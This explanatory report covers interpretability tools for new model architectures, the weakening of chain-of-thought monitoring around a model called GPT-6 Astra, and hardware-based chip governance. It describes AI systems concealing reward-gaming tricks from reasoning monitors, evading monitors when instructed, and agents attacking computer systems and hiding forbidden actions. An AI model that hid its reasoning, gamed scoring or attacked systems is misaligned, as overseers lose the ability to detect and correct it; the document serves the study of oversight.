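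Paulo and colleagues concluded that the tools largely worked "out-of-the-box". They did not test circuit-tracing tools, which depend more heavily on the architecture. A circuit is a chain of components that carries out a particular computation. In a transformer, attention scores directly measure how much each word draws on every earlier word, but Mamba has no such scores. *LaTIM* (2025) rewrites Mamba's calculation to separate each earlier word's contribution, so that a method designed for attention can be applied. This adaptation takes mathematics rather than retraining, so somebody has to do it once for each new kind of layer. The effort may be worthwhile, since *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) cites two studies that found circuits common to transformers and Mamba.

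### Reading a hybrid model's memory

Hybrid models create a further difficulty, because part of their memory lies outside the residual stream. The linear attention layers in Qwen3.5 store what they have read in a table of numbers, *S*, and update it after each token:

*S*_t = *α*_t(*I* − *β*_t *k*_t *k*_tᵀ)*S*_t−1 + *β*_t *k*_t *v*_tᵀ.

Here *α* determines how much the layer forgets, and *β* how strongly it writes. The last term is the new entry, which fills the whole table, but two short lists, *k* and *v*, determine its contents. For a table with 128 rows and 128 columns, the two lists contain 256 numbers in total, while the update contains 16,384. An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns features shaped like the residual stream, so a researcher can't use one in place of an update to the table.

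Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, redesigned the autoencoder so that its features have the same shape as the model's updates. To test a feature, Young replaced the model's own update with it at positions where the feature was active, then measured how much the model's final predictions changed. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions in the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, replacing the update changed the predictions less than deleting it did.

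Doing better than deletion is a fairly weak test, and the margin varied by layer. Deletion typically disturbed the predictions 2.7 times as much as replacement in layer 9, but only about 1.4 times as much in layers 1 and 17. The method also reached 88.1% on a 370-million-parameter model built on Mamba-2, a different recurrent design. Two related techniques, for predicting the effect of an edit and for steering the text, failed on that model. On the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, the replacement test result was at chance in the layer Young tried, which Young attributes to how the tool was trained. The tool therefore worked better on a different architecture than on a model five times larger in the same family.

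Someone who monitors only a hybrid model's residual stream can see what the model retrieves from its memory, but not what it has stored and not yet used. The probe or autoencoder would still run, with no warning that this information was missing.

### Diffusion models and repeated layers

A diffusion language model starts with a text in which some or all of the words are masked and fills them in over many steps, in almost any order. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two such models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two ordinary language models of similar size. Many positions in a diffusion model's text hold a mask instead of a word, so they had to train one set of autoencoders on masked positions and another on the rest. They also had to steer the model at every step instead of in a single pass, because it revises the text repeatedly.

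Their steering score adds the increase in the target concept to 0.3 times the improvement in fluency. A negative score means the damage to fluency outweighed the gain in the target concept.

| Layer | Qwen-2.5-7B | Dream-7B, better of the two autoencoders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.38 |

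Dream did better at five of the six layers, but Wang and colleagues intervened at each of 30 steps, so they had many more chances to push it in the intended direction. The result therefore doesn't mean that Dream's features are cleaner or easier to find.

A standard check on autoencoders also became harder to interpret. Researchers often replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts. In Dream's early layers, the replacement sometimes improved the predictions. An improvement means the reconstruction differs from the original activations, so a low penalty no longer shows that the autoencoder copied them faithfully.

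Wang and colleagues then applied autoencoders trained on the original Dream to the version tuned to follow instructions. The autoencoders worked almost as well as ones trained on the tuned model at five of the six layers, but not at layer 27. This is a problem for reusing them, because steering had worked best at that layer.

Recurrent-depth models have been harder to interpret. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examined how Huginn-3.5B, which runs the same layers repeatedly, does arithmetic. If the model solved (2 + 3) × 4 in steps, as a person would, a lens might show 5 among its most likely outputs in an early pass and 20 in a later one. The experiments found only limited evidence of such steps. The lens results depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method, even within the repeated block.

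The model may not do this kind of step-by-step reasoning, or the lenses may fail to detect it. The first explanation is plausible because extra passes improved Huginn's results only slightly and left it well behind models that write out their reasoning. If the first explanation is right, the experiment can't show whether the tools would work on a recurrent model that reasons well, which is the case that matters for safety.

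### Whether different networks learn the same concepts

Retraining would be less of a burden if all capable networks represented the world in much the same way, because researchers could then translate a finished tool from one network to another. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) looked for such agreement between Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m, a small transformer, in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each of Mamba's 12,288 features, they found the Pythia feature with the greatest overlap, meaning the number of tokens on which both were active divided by the number on which at least one was. For 99.98% of Mamba's features, this overlap was above 0.35, which they counted as strong alignment.

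That figure is much weaker evidence than it sounds. The highest overlap for any pair was 0.41, which means two features active equally often would share about 58% of their tokens. Nagaraj and colleagues set the cut-off after seeing the range of results, and they did not compare the results with random pairs. Each Mamba feature also had 32,768 candidate matches. A Pythia feature active on every token would have an overlap of 0.4 with any Mamba feature active on 40% of them, whatever either represented. Nagaraj and colleagues do cite an earlier comparison of Mamba-130m with Pythia that used correlations and also found broad agreement.

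There were only three exceptions, but they are suggestive. One Mamba feature responded to slashes in web addresses, hyphens in school grades and capital letters inside Spanish words. Its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suspect that a fixed-size memory forces Mamba to pack unrelated formatting patterns together, but one pair of features isn't enough to establish that.

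When Young retrained the autoencoder on the same model from a different random start, fewer than 1% of the individual features closely matched, though the numbers of features in two broad groups stayed fairly stable. If one model can yield such different sets of features, a failure to match features across two models doesn't prove that the models work differently. Networks might also be similar in their overall organisation without this helping anyone move a particular feature detector between them.

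A stricter test is to translate between two models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent whole passages, without any pairs known to come from the same passage. The translator has to match the two sets using only how the embeddings in each are arranged. Researchers did this in 2025 with several text-embedding models, which is evidence that the models share structure. But most of those models were transformers, and a translation that preserves a passage's topic could still lose the much subtler difference between a sincere answer and a deceptive one.

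### What carries over and what it costs

Trained artefacts, such as the weights of a probe or an autoencoder, transferred worst. They depend on particular positions in one model's activations, which another model won't necessarily use in the same way. They transferred well only between the two versions of Dream, one of which is derived from the other.

The algorithms for training the tools transferred much better. Probes needed almost no changes for Mamba, and sparse autoencoders worked on diffusion models once Wang and colleagues had decided which positions to use. Within one architecture, a stable interface makes improvements even easier to adopt. The Jacobian lens, an Anthropic tool, measures how small changes in a layer's activations affect the model's output and averages the results into one linear map for each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better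 version that leaves out groups of activations whose readings are mostly noise. It is still one linear map per layer, so people can switch to it without changing their other software.

Research questions and their labelled examples carried over to new architectures best. The question of whether a model internally represents its answer as false applies to any system that answers questions. Paulo and colleagues reused the Alice and Bob datasets from earlier work on transformers with only light changes to the code. New architectures also raise questions that don't arise for models that always write from left to right, such as how the order of filling in words affects accuracy. On a set of school mathematics problems, Dream got 8% right when it filled in words in random order and 59% with the best of the other orders that Wang and colleagues tried.

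Few researchers publish how much money or chip time retraining takes, but the sizes of the tools give some idea. Mamba-130m has 768 numbers in its residual stream, so a linear probe has 769 parameters. The autoencoder that Nagaraj and colleagues trained for one of its layers has about 19 million. Autoencoders for all 24 layers would have about 450 million, three and a half times as many as the model. Young trained on 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, much less text than developers use to train a model, but for only a few layers.

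Tools that translate activations into text cost far more to replace. They use two copies of the original model. One describes activations in text and is as large as the original, while the other reconstructs the activations from that text and includes every layer up to a middle or late one. Together the copies have one and a half to two times as many weights as the original, and training them requires generating a great many descriptions. This may be manageable for a small open model, but probably only the developer of a frontier model could afford to do it for that model, and only the developer has the weights.

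### Anthropic's shorter horizon

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had changed its priorities (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components and explaining how these work together. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new work that describes models at other levels of abstraction. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activity into text was proving feasible. Anthropic already bases some of the monitors it runs on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

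The team was also responding to immediate needs. It has to investigate cases in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and it expects models' written reasoning to become a less complete guide to what they are doing. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes their move from ambitious reverse-engineering to trying to solve problems directly.

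Uncertainty about architecture is some reason to plan over a short horizon. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year of a change that makes a planned method useless. A six-month project would have an 84% chance of still being relevant when it finished, and a three-year project only 34%. Developers also release new models every few months and have to retrain most of their tools for each one. Adapting those tools to a new architecture would add to an expense they already have, so a company gains less from a long-lasting tool than an outside group that can't afford to retrain so often.

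Developers have good reasons to pay for a monitor that works on their next model, but less reason to find out whether the same approach would work on a design they don't plan to build. Independent funders could pay for that research. The most durable things to fund are probably labelled datasets, models with planted false answers, and training code that others can adapt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code, along with finished tools for popular open models.

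The existing experiments don't show how well any of this would work after a more radical change. Most used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Young's result on the larger Qwen model is a reason not to assume that success will continue at greater size. All the alternatives were also familiar designs that process language through layers with a residual stream. A system that kept rewriting its own weights could change what an activation meant after a researcher had trained a probe on it. A funder could start by choosing one fixed set of questions, planted lies and training code, running it on each new open architecture soon after release, and publishing the detection rate and the engineering hours required.

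## Reading a model's reasoning when it moves out of words

Researchers have to retrain probes and autoencoders for almost every new model. A monitor that reads the chain of thought needs much less upkeep, because it only has to read ordinary language. Reasoning models made this monitoring possible in 2024, and OpenAI made it central to its safety work. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which appears to do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The monitors still run on Astra, but they have less reasoning to read.

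### Why the reasoning was readable

Reasoning models write notes because they can't solve hard problems without them. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) traced this to the transformer's design. While the model works on one token, information only moves up through the layers. A result from a high layer can get back to a low one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A long calculation in which each step needs the previous result therefore has to pass through visible text. Korbak added that monitoring also works because models struggle to keep information out of their reasoning, even when told to.

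In March 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, showed that reading a model's reasoning was useful in practice. The researchers gave reasoning models such as o3-mini programming tasks and had a second model read their reasoning for signs of cheating on the scoring. This could catch far more cheating than monitoring only the models' actions and outputs. GPT-4o did the job well although it was weaker than o3-mini, so a monitor doesn't have to be as capable as the model it monitors. Some automated monitoring is necessary in any case, because agents generate too much activity for people to follow without help from AI, according to a researcher cited in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

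The method also depends on how developers train their models. A model rewarded only for results has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention in its notes, but scoring the notes as well may teach it to write notes that look good. According to Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI saw this early and hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model from users, mainly so that nobody would later have a reason to supervise it. OpenAI has tried to avoid scoring the reasoning since, but later found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It saw no clear loss of monitorability.

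Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's analysis of a small training run in which the training process could see the model's reasoning and so put pressure on it. The share of scoring tricks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and solutions that looked like cheating became 26% more common. In a similar run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its tricks about as often as before.

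In July 2025 researchers from competing laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, joined staff of the UK AI Security Institute in asking developers to protect the ability to monitor models' written reasoning. The group, which included Pachocki, called readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They accepted that monitors would miss some misbehaviour and recommended using them alongside other safety methods. They also asked frontier developers to consider how their design decisions would affect monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the EU's code of practice turned a related request, to report on monitorability, into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

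### Written steps and repeated passes

A model with recurrent depth has less architectural reason to write notes. Suppose someone buys three boxes of 12 eggs, breaks eight and shares the rest equally among four neighbours. The table compares two ways a model could work out each neighbour's share.

| Step | Reasoning in words | Reasoning through repeated passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reads the question, runs all its layers and writes "3 × 12 = 36" | Reads the question and turns it into an internal state, *h*₀ |
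| 2 | Reads the question and its note, runs all its layers again and writes "36 − 8 = 28" | Runs a block of layers on *h*₀ to get *h*₁ |
| 3 | Reads everything so far and writes "28 ÷ 4 = 7" | Runs the same block on *h*₁ to get *h*₂, and perhaps again to get *h*₃ |
| 4 | Answers 7 | Answers 7 |
| What a monitor can read | Each intermediate result | The answer |

In symbols, each pass computes

*h*_{i+1} = *F*(*h*_i, *x*),

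where *x* is the question and *F* is the repeated block, with the same weights every time. The states may not correspond neatly to 36 and 28. Experiments on Huginn-3.5B found little evidence of such tidy steps. A model can also combine the two methods, making a few extra passes for each token while still writing notes.

Depth is the number of layers a model applies in sequence before it outputs a token. A model with 60 layers that runs 20 of them three times has a depth of 40 + 3 × 20 = 100. Repeating layers adds no weights, so a developer can get better performance from a smaller, cheaper model. But written reasoning still allows far more sequential computation. Even without repeating layers, the 60-layer model could apply up to 60,000 layers in sequence over 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

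Raschka argues that reusing layers does not by itself suppress a chain of thought. Extra passes may reduce the number of steps the model needs to write out, but training a larger model would have the same effect. That is a good reason not to treat every looped model as unreadable. However, a developer can add depth more easily to a looped model. Running the 20 layers 30 times instead of three would raise the depth from 100 to 640 without adding any weights, though the model would have to learn to use the extra passes.

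### What is known about Astra

The Information published the first report, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, at the start of September 2026. It relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, according to Hashim's *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026). TechCrunch then reported on 2 September that Astra's use of recurrent depth was limited but had alarmed safety researchers. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reproduces part of the TechCrunch article.

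OpenAI disputed The Information's account of the effect on transparency. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, but said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Three months later, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, still described Astra as only "reportedly" a looped transformer. Astra therefore probably uses some recurrence, though probably not much.

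Pachocki's figure is reassuring about the architecture. GPT-4 could do little in a single step, and doubling the depth is a small change compared with the thousandfold increase possible with 1,000 written tokens. But depth limits only how many operations a model can do in sequence, and a better-trained model may do much more useful work within the same limit. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much Astra does without words.

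Many of the critics worried more about what would come next than about Astra itself. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, didn't know whether Astra was much less monitorable than earlier models, but feared that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence enormously. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, expected models to progress naturally towards reasoning almost entirely in their internal states. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines if the report was true. Several experts told Kahn that other companies would probably copy the technique and take it further.

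Pachocki replied that monitoring might become harder, but for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture. *An Alien Mind*, published days later, gives three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those interactions. Models are also getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning. Finally, better pretraining makes them much smarter even when they write nothing down. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing", though the monitoring remained critical for studying Astra.

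### Measuring what a monitor can still catch

Developers need a separate test of how well a monitor still works, and OpenAI published one in *Monitoring Monitorability*. It scores a monitor by

true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases and correctly clears 95% of harmless ones scores 0.76. One that flags everything scores zero, because it clears none of the harmless ones. Using this test, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) released most of the datasets and the scoring code, so outsiders can now repeat much of the test.

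Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra did worse than earlier models on OpenAI's standard tests of this kind. OpenAI says the evidence that Astra could escape its monitors comes largely from tests in which researchers instructed it to try. It also says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. That may be true, but it is harder to confirm when the chain of thought contains less evidence of misbehaviour.

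In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what affects monitorability at each stage of a model's development. It used two indirect measures: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and controllability, or how well it can deliberately change its written reasoning. Lower pretraining loss and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI calls the measures imperfect, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

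Controllability was initially low, with scores from 0.1% to 15.4% across the 13 models OpenAI tested in March 2026. Larger models scored higher, while longer reasoning and more training after pretraining lowered the scores. The November result for reinforcement learning points the other way, so more training may not keep controllability low. Some models were also released without being tested. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its reasoning than any current model, which nobody knew at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

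A model's reasoning without words is easier to measure in familiar units, because researchers can use METR's time horizon and stop the model from writing notes. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* did this for 14 models on 43 benchmarks and found that the horizon had doubled about once a year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* then tested Astra.

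| Model or forecast | 50% time horizon without written reasoning |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | About 3 minutes |
| Forecast for 2028, from data up to April 2026 | 7 minutes |
| Forecast for the end of the decade, from the same data | 30 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably 15 to 40 minutes, possibly 8 to 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra on mathematics only, UK AI Security Institute | 30 minutes |

At one doubling a year, going from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 minutes would take 2.3 to 3.7 years, but Astra arrived about five months after the forecasters' data ended. The range is so wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks in the suite. It improved most on tasks that need many sequential steps. Extra depth should produce this pattern, though the pattern doesn't prove that depth was the cause.

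These horizons also roughly indicate how much reasoning stays readable. With written reasoning, the best models had passed METR's 16-hour limit by spring 2026. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but a model that can do half-hour tasks without writing out its reasoning probably still has to write a good deal to finish a day-long one. A monitor would be better able to catch a plan that unfolds over a long project than a single bad decision that takes only a few minutes' thought.

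Researchers disagree about how much of the jump comes from Astra's design. draganover collects evidence that lower pretraining loss reliably improves reasoning without words, and that architecture can add to the effect. The post's figures are in Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written digest that should be read with some caution. Astra reportedly scores about 6.6 standard deviations above the line that fits earlier models on one benchmark. OpenAI's analysis included Astra when fitting the line, which made Astra appear to be on trend. The line for earlier models is imprecise because it is based on only a few of them, and recurrence wasn't the only thing that changed. But if the figure is even roughly right, Pachocki's claim that the difficulty doesn't depend on architecture is only partly true.

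The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, from outside testing of models before their release, that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Keeping the design fixed

One response is to treat readable reasoning as a feature that developers must preserve, even if another design would be cheaper or more capable. Developers would have to keep the model compatible with the safety tool, instead of adapting the tool to the model as is usual.

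The case for keeping reasoning readable starts with how useful it has been. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue from that attack and similar incidents that AI must not become more capable in ways that make it harder for people to scrutinise. No other tool has a comparable record on frontier models. Giving it up may also be hard to reverse, because once companies have built their products, chips and expertise around opaque reasoning, going back would mean accepting a worse product. Keeping reasoning readable therefore has value as a real option, since a developer can still switch to opaque reasoning later.

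The main drawback of keeping to the older design is that it could put a company at a disadvantage to its rivals. Suppose recurrent depth would cut a company's $10 billion annual computing bill by a fifth. Keeping to the older design would then cost it $2 billion a year, while everyone would share the safety benefit. The company would lose no customers if all its rivals kept to the older design too. Mowshowitz therefore suggested that laws might be necessary to prevent a race to the bottom. The disadvantage may be smaller than it looks, because a company that can't monitor its agents may not be able to use them for its most valuable work. Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by confidence in monitoring.

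A ban on recurrent depth would not be enough to keep reasoning in words, because better pretraining also reduces a model's need to write out its reasoning. Developers would also have to stop improving pretraining, as they would under proposed limits on pretraining loss. Even then, changes in architecture could keep improving models' ability to reason without words.

It would make more sense for developers to commit to keeping models monitorable than to commit to a particular architecture. A developer could promise that no model it deploys will exceed a stated time horizon without written reasoning, or fall below a stated monitorability score, and leave its engineers free to choose the architecture. The Pentagon similarly fixes an interface and lets suppliers change what is behind it. Redwood Research already recommends that companies track the horizon, because it gives a lower bound on how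 much reasoning a monitor could miss and the tests are cheap to run. Unlike a ban on looping, a limit would also cover larger models. However, Astra's results show that the tests need harder tasks.

Training might preserve the property for longer. Since longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor, a company could use a smaller model that writes more, and pay for the extra inference. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose adding a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning *C* reduces uncertainty about the output *Y*:

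*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*C*).

If four outputs are equally likely, the uncertainty *H*(*Y*) is 2 bits. Reasoning that leaves two of them possible provides 1 bit, and reasoning that leaves only one provides 2. The method needs no labelled examples and doesn't train the model against a monitor. It improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less readable. But it puts training pressure on the chain of thought, which OpenAI tries to avoid. Success on test models also doesn't show that it would work on a model as strong as Astra.

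### Building a successor before the old tool fails

The alternative is to build the successor to chain-of-thought monitors that Pachocki named as a possible milestone in the proposal for common limits on training. Pachocki sees promise in training monitors that combine written reasoning with direct access to a network's activations. Tools that translate activations into text are one candidate. Such a monitor could detect reasoning that the model never writes down, but it would depend on the architecture in all the same ways as probes.

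Some people doubt that a successor monitor will be ready in time. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI has no promising backup, since it doesn't yet use other white-box techniques, though it is increasing its investment in them. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that going past such a limit is safe, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. A milestone defined only as "a successor" would be easy to declare met, so it would have to specify what the new monitor must catch and on which models.

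The old tool can help with that while it still works, because a readable chain of thought shows researchers real cases of misbehaviour on which to test the new one. Suppose both monitors watch the same work, and people check everything they flag. The old monitor finds 60 real cases and the new one finds 50, including 40 that the old one also found. Together they have found 70. If they find cases independently of each other, the estimated total is

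60 × 50 / 40 = 75,

so about five cases have escaped both. Monitors that tend to miss the same cases would make this estimate too low, which is a reason to want a successor that relies on something other than words. As the old monitor finds fewer cases, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes unreliable. With no overlap, there is no estimate at all.

Preserving readable reasoning therefore helps researchers replace chain-of-thought monitoring, because each extra year of readable notes gives them more cases for testing a replacement. They may not have many such years. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, it is very likely that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will no longer be able to do the job OpenAI now uses it for.

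## Engineering proposals for governing AI chips

Researchers can retrain a probe or replace a monitor whenever a new model appears, but a chip stays in use for years, and its manufacturer can't redesign it after selling it. An engineer who builds a governance mechanism into a chip therefore has to guess how developers will use the chip later, perhaps with methods that don't exist yet.

Even so, chips are an attractive place to intervene. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists two of the reasons: inspectors can measure computing power, and only a few companies have enough of it for frontier work. Most proposals use one of four mechanisms, some of which depend much more than others on how developers build AI.

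### What the main designs assume

A location check uses the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = *ct*/2,

where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 6 milliseconds puts the chip within 900 km, and probably within 600 km, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that delay-based checks have already run on NVIDIA's H100 chips. They work for any kind of AI, as long as the key stays inside the chip. But they don't show who is using the chip, and a foreign customer can rent one over the internet without moving it.

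Under a usage licence, a chip stops working, or won't run certain jobs, unless it has a current permit. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* describes a plan by Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Requiring a licence to operate a chip at all depends little on AI methods, but requiring one only for training runs above a compute threshold has all the weaknesses of the threshold.

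Proof of computation is a signed record of the software and data that a chip loaded and the work it did. An auditor could use it to check a developer's claim about the size of a training run. This check assumes that the auditor knows which computations matter, and those changed when reasoning models arrived.

One proposal is to limit how many other chips a chip can exchange data with quickly. People could still use small groups of chips freely, but they could not join thousands into a training cluster. This assumes that dangerous training needs many closely connected chips. Reinforcement learning has already weakened that assumption, because a model's attempts at different tasks can run on separate groups of chips, and only the resulting updates have to be combined.

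| Mechanism | What it checks | What it assumes about AI methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location check | The chip's distance from known servers | Only that these chips matter |
| Licence to operate | Whether an authority has approved the chip's use | Only that these chips matter |
| Proof of computation | Software, data and number of operations | Auditors can tell which computations matter |
| Limit on links | How many chips exchange data quickly | Training needs many closely connected chips |

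### Hardware with rules that can change

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes devices called flexHEGs, which could support all four mechanisms and others nobody has thought of yet. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler chip called a guarantee processor. This processor could read all data and instructions going to and from the AI chip, and could also encrypt and sign data.

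Suppose a developer wants to prove that a training run stayed below an agreed limit. The guarantee processor on each chip counts the operations and signs its count. The processors then exchange their counts over encrypted connections, add them up and issue a signed statement that the total was under the limit. An outsider can check the signature without learning the exact total, the code or the data.

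The same hardware could enforce rules as well as verify claims. For example, it could refuse to continue a large training run unless the developer had tested the model along the way. To keep the rules current, the guarantee processor could require a firmware update every three months, say, and block the AI chip if the owner didn't install it. (Firmware is the low-level software that controls a device.)

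In finance terms, this is a real option, because the buyer pays for the processor and enclosure now and chooses the rules later. If governments had agreed in 2023 to count only pretraining compute, they could have started counting reinforcement learning too once reasoning models appeared, without replacing any chips. They could also lower a threshold as algorithms improved. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices might block the training of especially risky types of model above a low compute limit, so governments worried about recurrent-depth models could restrict them while still allowing small experiments.

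An update can only use what the hardware can measure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists five possible sources of information: the AI chip's memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters and power use. Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor fast enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's capacity. That is plenty for spot checks, because if 1% of the results were false, 500 random checks would have less than a 1% chance of missing them all. But a future rule that required a detailed analysis of the whole model might need far more computing power than the processor has, and an update couldn't add more.

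Someone also has to write the new rules. Petrie and colleagues accept that adapting the verification methods to new technology may be slow and expensive, though they hope AI coding tools will help. A chip may never be able to tell some uses apart. For example, a search for weaknesses in a computer system looks the same whether the person running it intends to repair or exploit them.

### Security and control over updates

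The amount of physical protection a device needs depends on its purpose. If the device is used to verify claims, inspectors only need to see signs of tampering, so seals and cameras like those used to monitor nuclear materials might be enough. To enforce rules on an owner willing to break them openly, the enclosure would have to detect an attack and erase the secret keys, or permanently disable the AI chip, before the attacker got through.

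Small security devices with this kind of protection already exist. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under the US standard FIPS 140, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, but researchers did break an older IBM device, and it is unknown how well the current ones would resist a government. AI chips also give off far more heat than most security devices, so engineers would have to remove it without giving attackers a way in.

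Governments would have to trust the design too. Petrie and colleagues want it to be open source, so that rival states can inspect it and compare randomly chosen chips with the published plans. One way to guard against a hidden flaw is to use three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act only when two agree. This wouldn't help if all three ran the same faulty rule.

Whoever controls the updates has great power over the chips' owners. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. However, a chip that stops without a regular update gives similar power to anyone who can withhold the update. Petrie and colleagues' main safeguard is to require several major states to approve any rule change.

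Suppose five states vote independently on updates, and each has a 90% chance of approving a sensible one and a 20% chance of approving an abusive one.

| Approvals required | Chance that a sensible update passes | Chance that an abusive update passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.03% |

Requiring unanimity almost eliminates abuse but blocks two in five sensible updates, and real governments would probably disagree more than this figure implies about a new AI method that helped one of them. The flexibility that makes the hardware worth buying could then go unused. Petrie and Aarne allow for different approval rules for different kinds of update, so a security repair could need fewer votes than a new restriction. The parties would also need a rule for deadlock. If chips stopped working after three months without agreement, one dissatisfied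 state might be able to threaten every data centre with a shutdown by withholding its vote.

States could also use the devices only to verify claims, with no power to block anything. Petrie and colleagues argue that this would give governments no coercive power they don't already have. Their simple model of such an agreement suggests it would be stable if a state that broke it had at most a 75% chance of winning the resulting race, the race carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and winning wasn't much more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. The arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth *V*, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0, then breaking the agreement is worth

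0.75 × 0.9 × *V* = 0.675*V*,

which exceeds 1 only when *V* is above about 1.5. A new method that let a cheating state pull ahead before anyone noticed would make the agreement less stable. If it raised the chance of winning to 95%, cheating would pay whenever *V* was above about 1.2.

### Prototypes, costs and delays

Existing prototypes cover only parts of this design. One flexHEG prototype takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use, which are hard to falsify without altering the hardware. Power patterns could help identify the type of work a chip is doing, but a new training method would require learning the patterns again. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have worked on software that produces signed records of how a developer trained a model. The software relies on security features already in processors, and in early 2025 NVIDIA's version of those features didn't yet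 work across several linked servers. Such software can support a developer's claims, but it can't stop the developer from doing other work without it.

Petrie and Aarne give rough guesses of the cost increase buyers would accept, but they don't estimate what a finished device would cost. They guess that buyers would accept 1% to 2% in typical cases ($100 million to $200 million for a $10 billion data centre), 5% if regulations required it ($500 million) and 20% with strong support from leaders ($2 billion).

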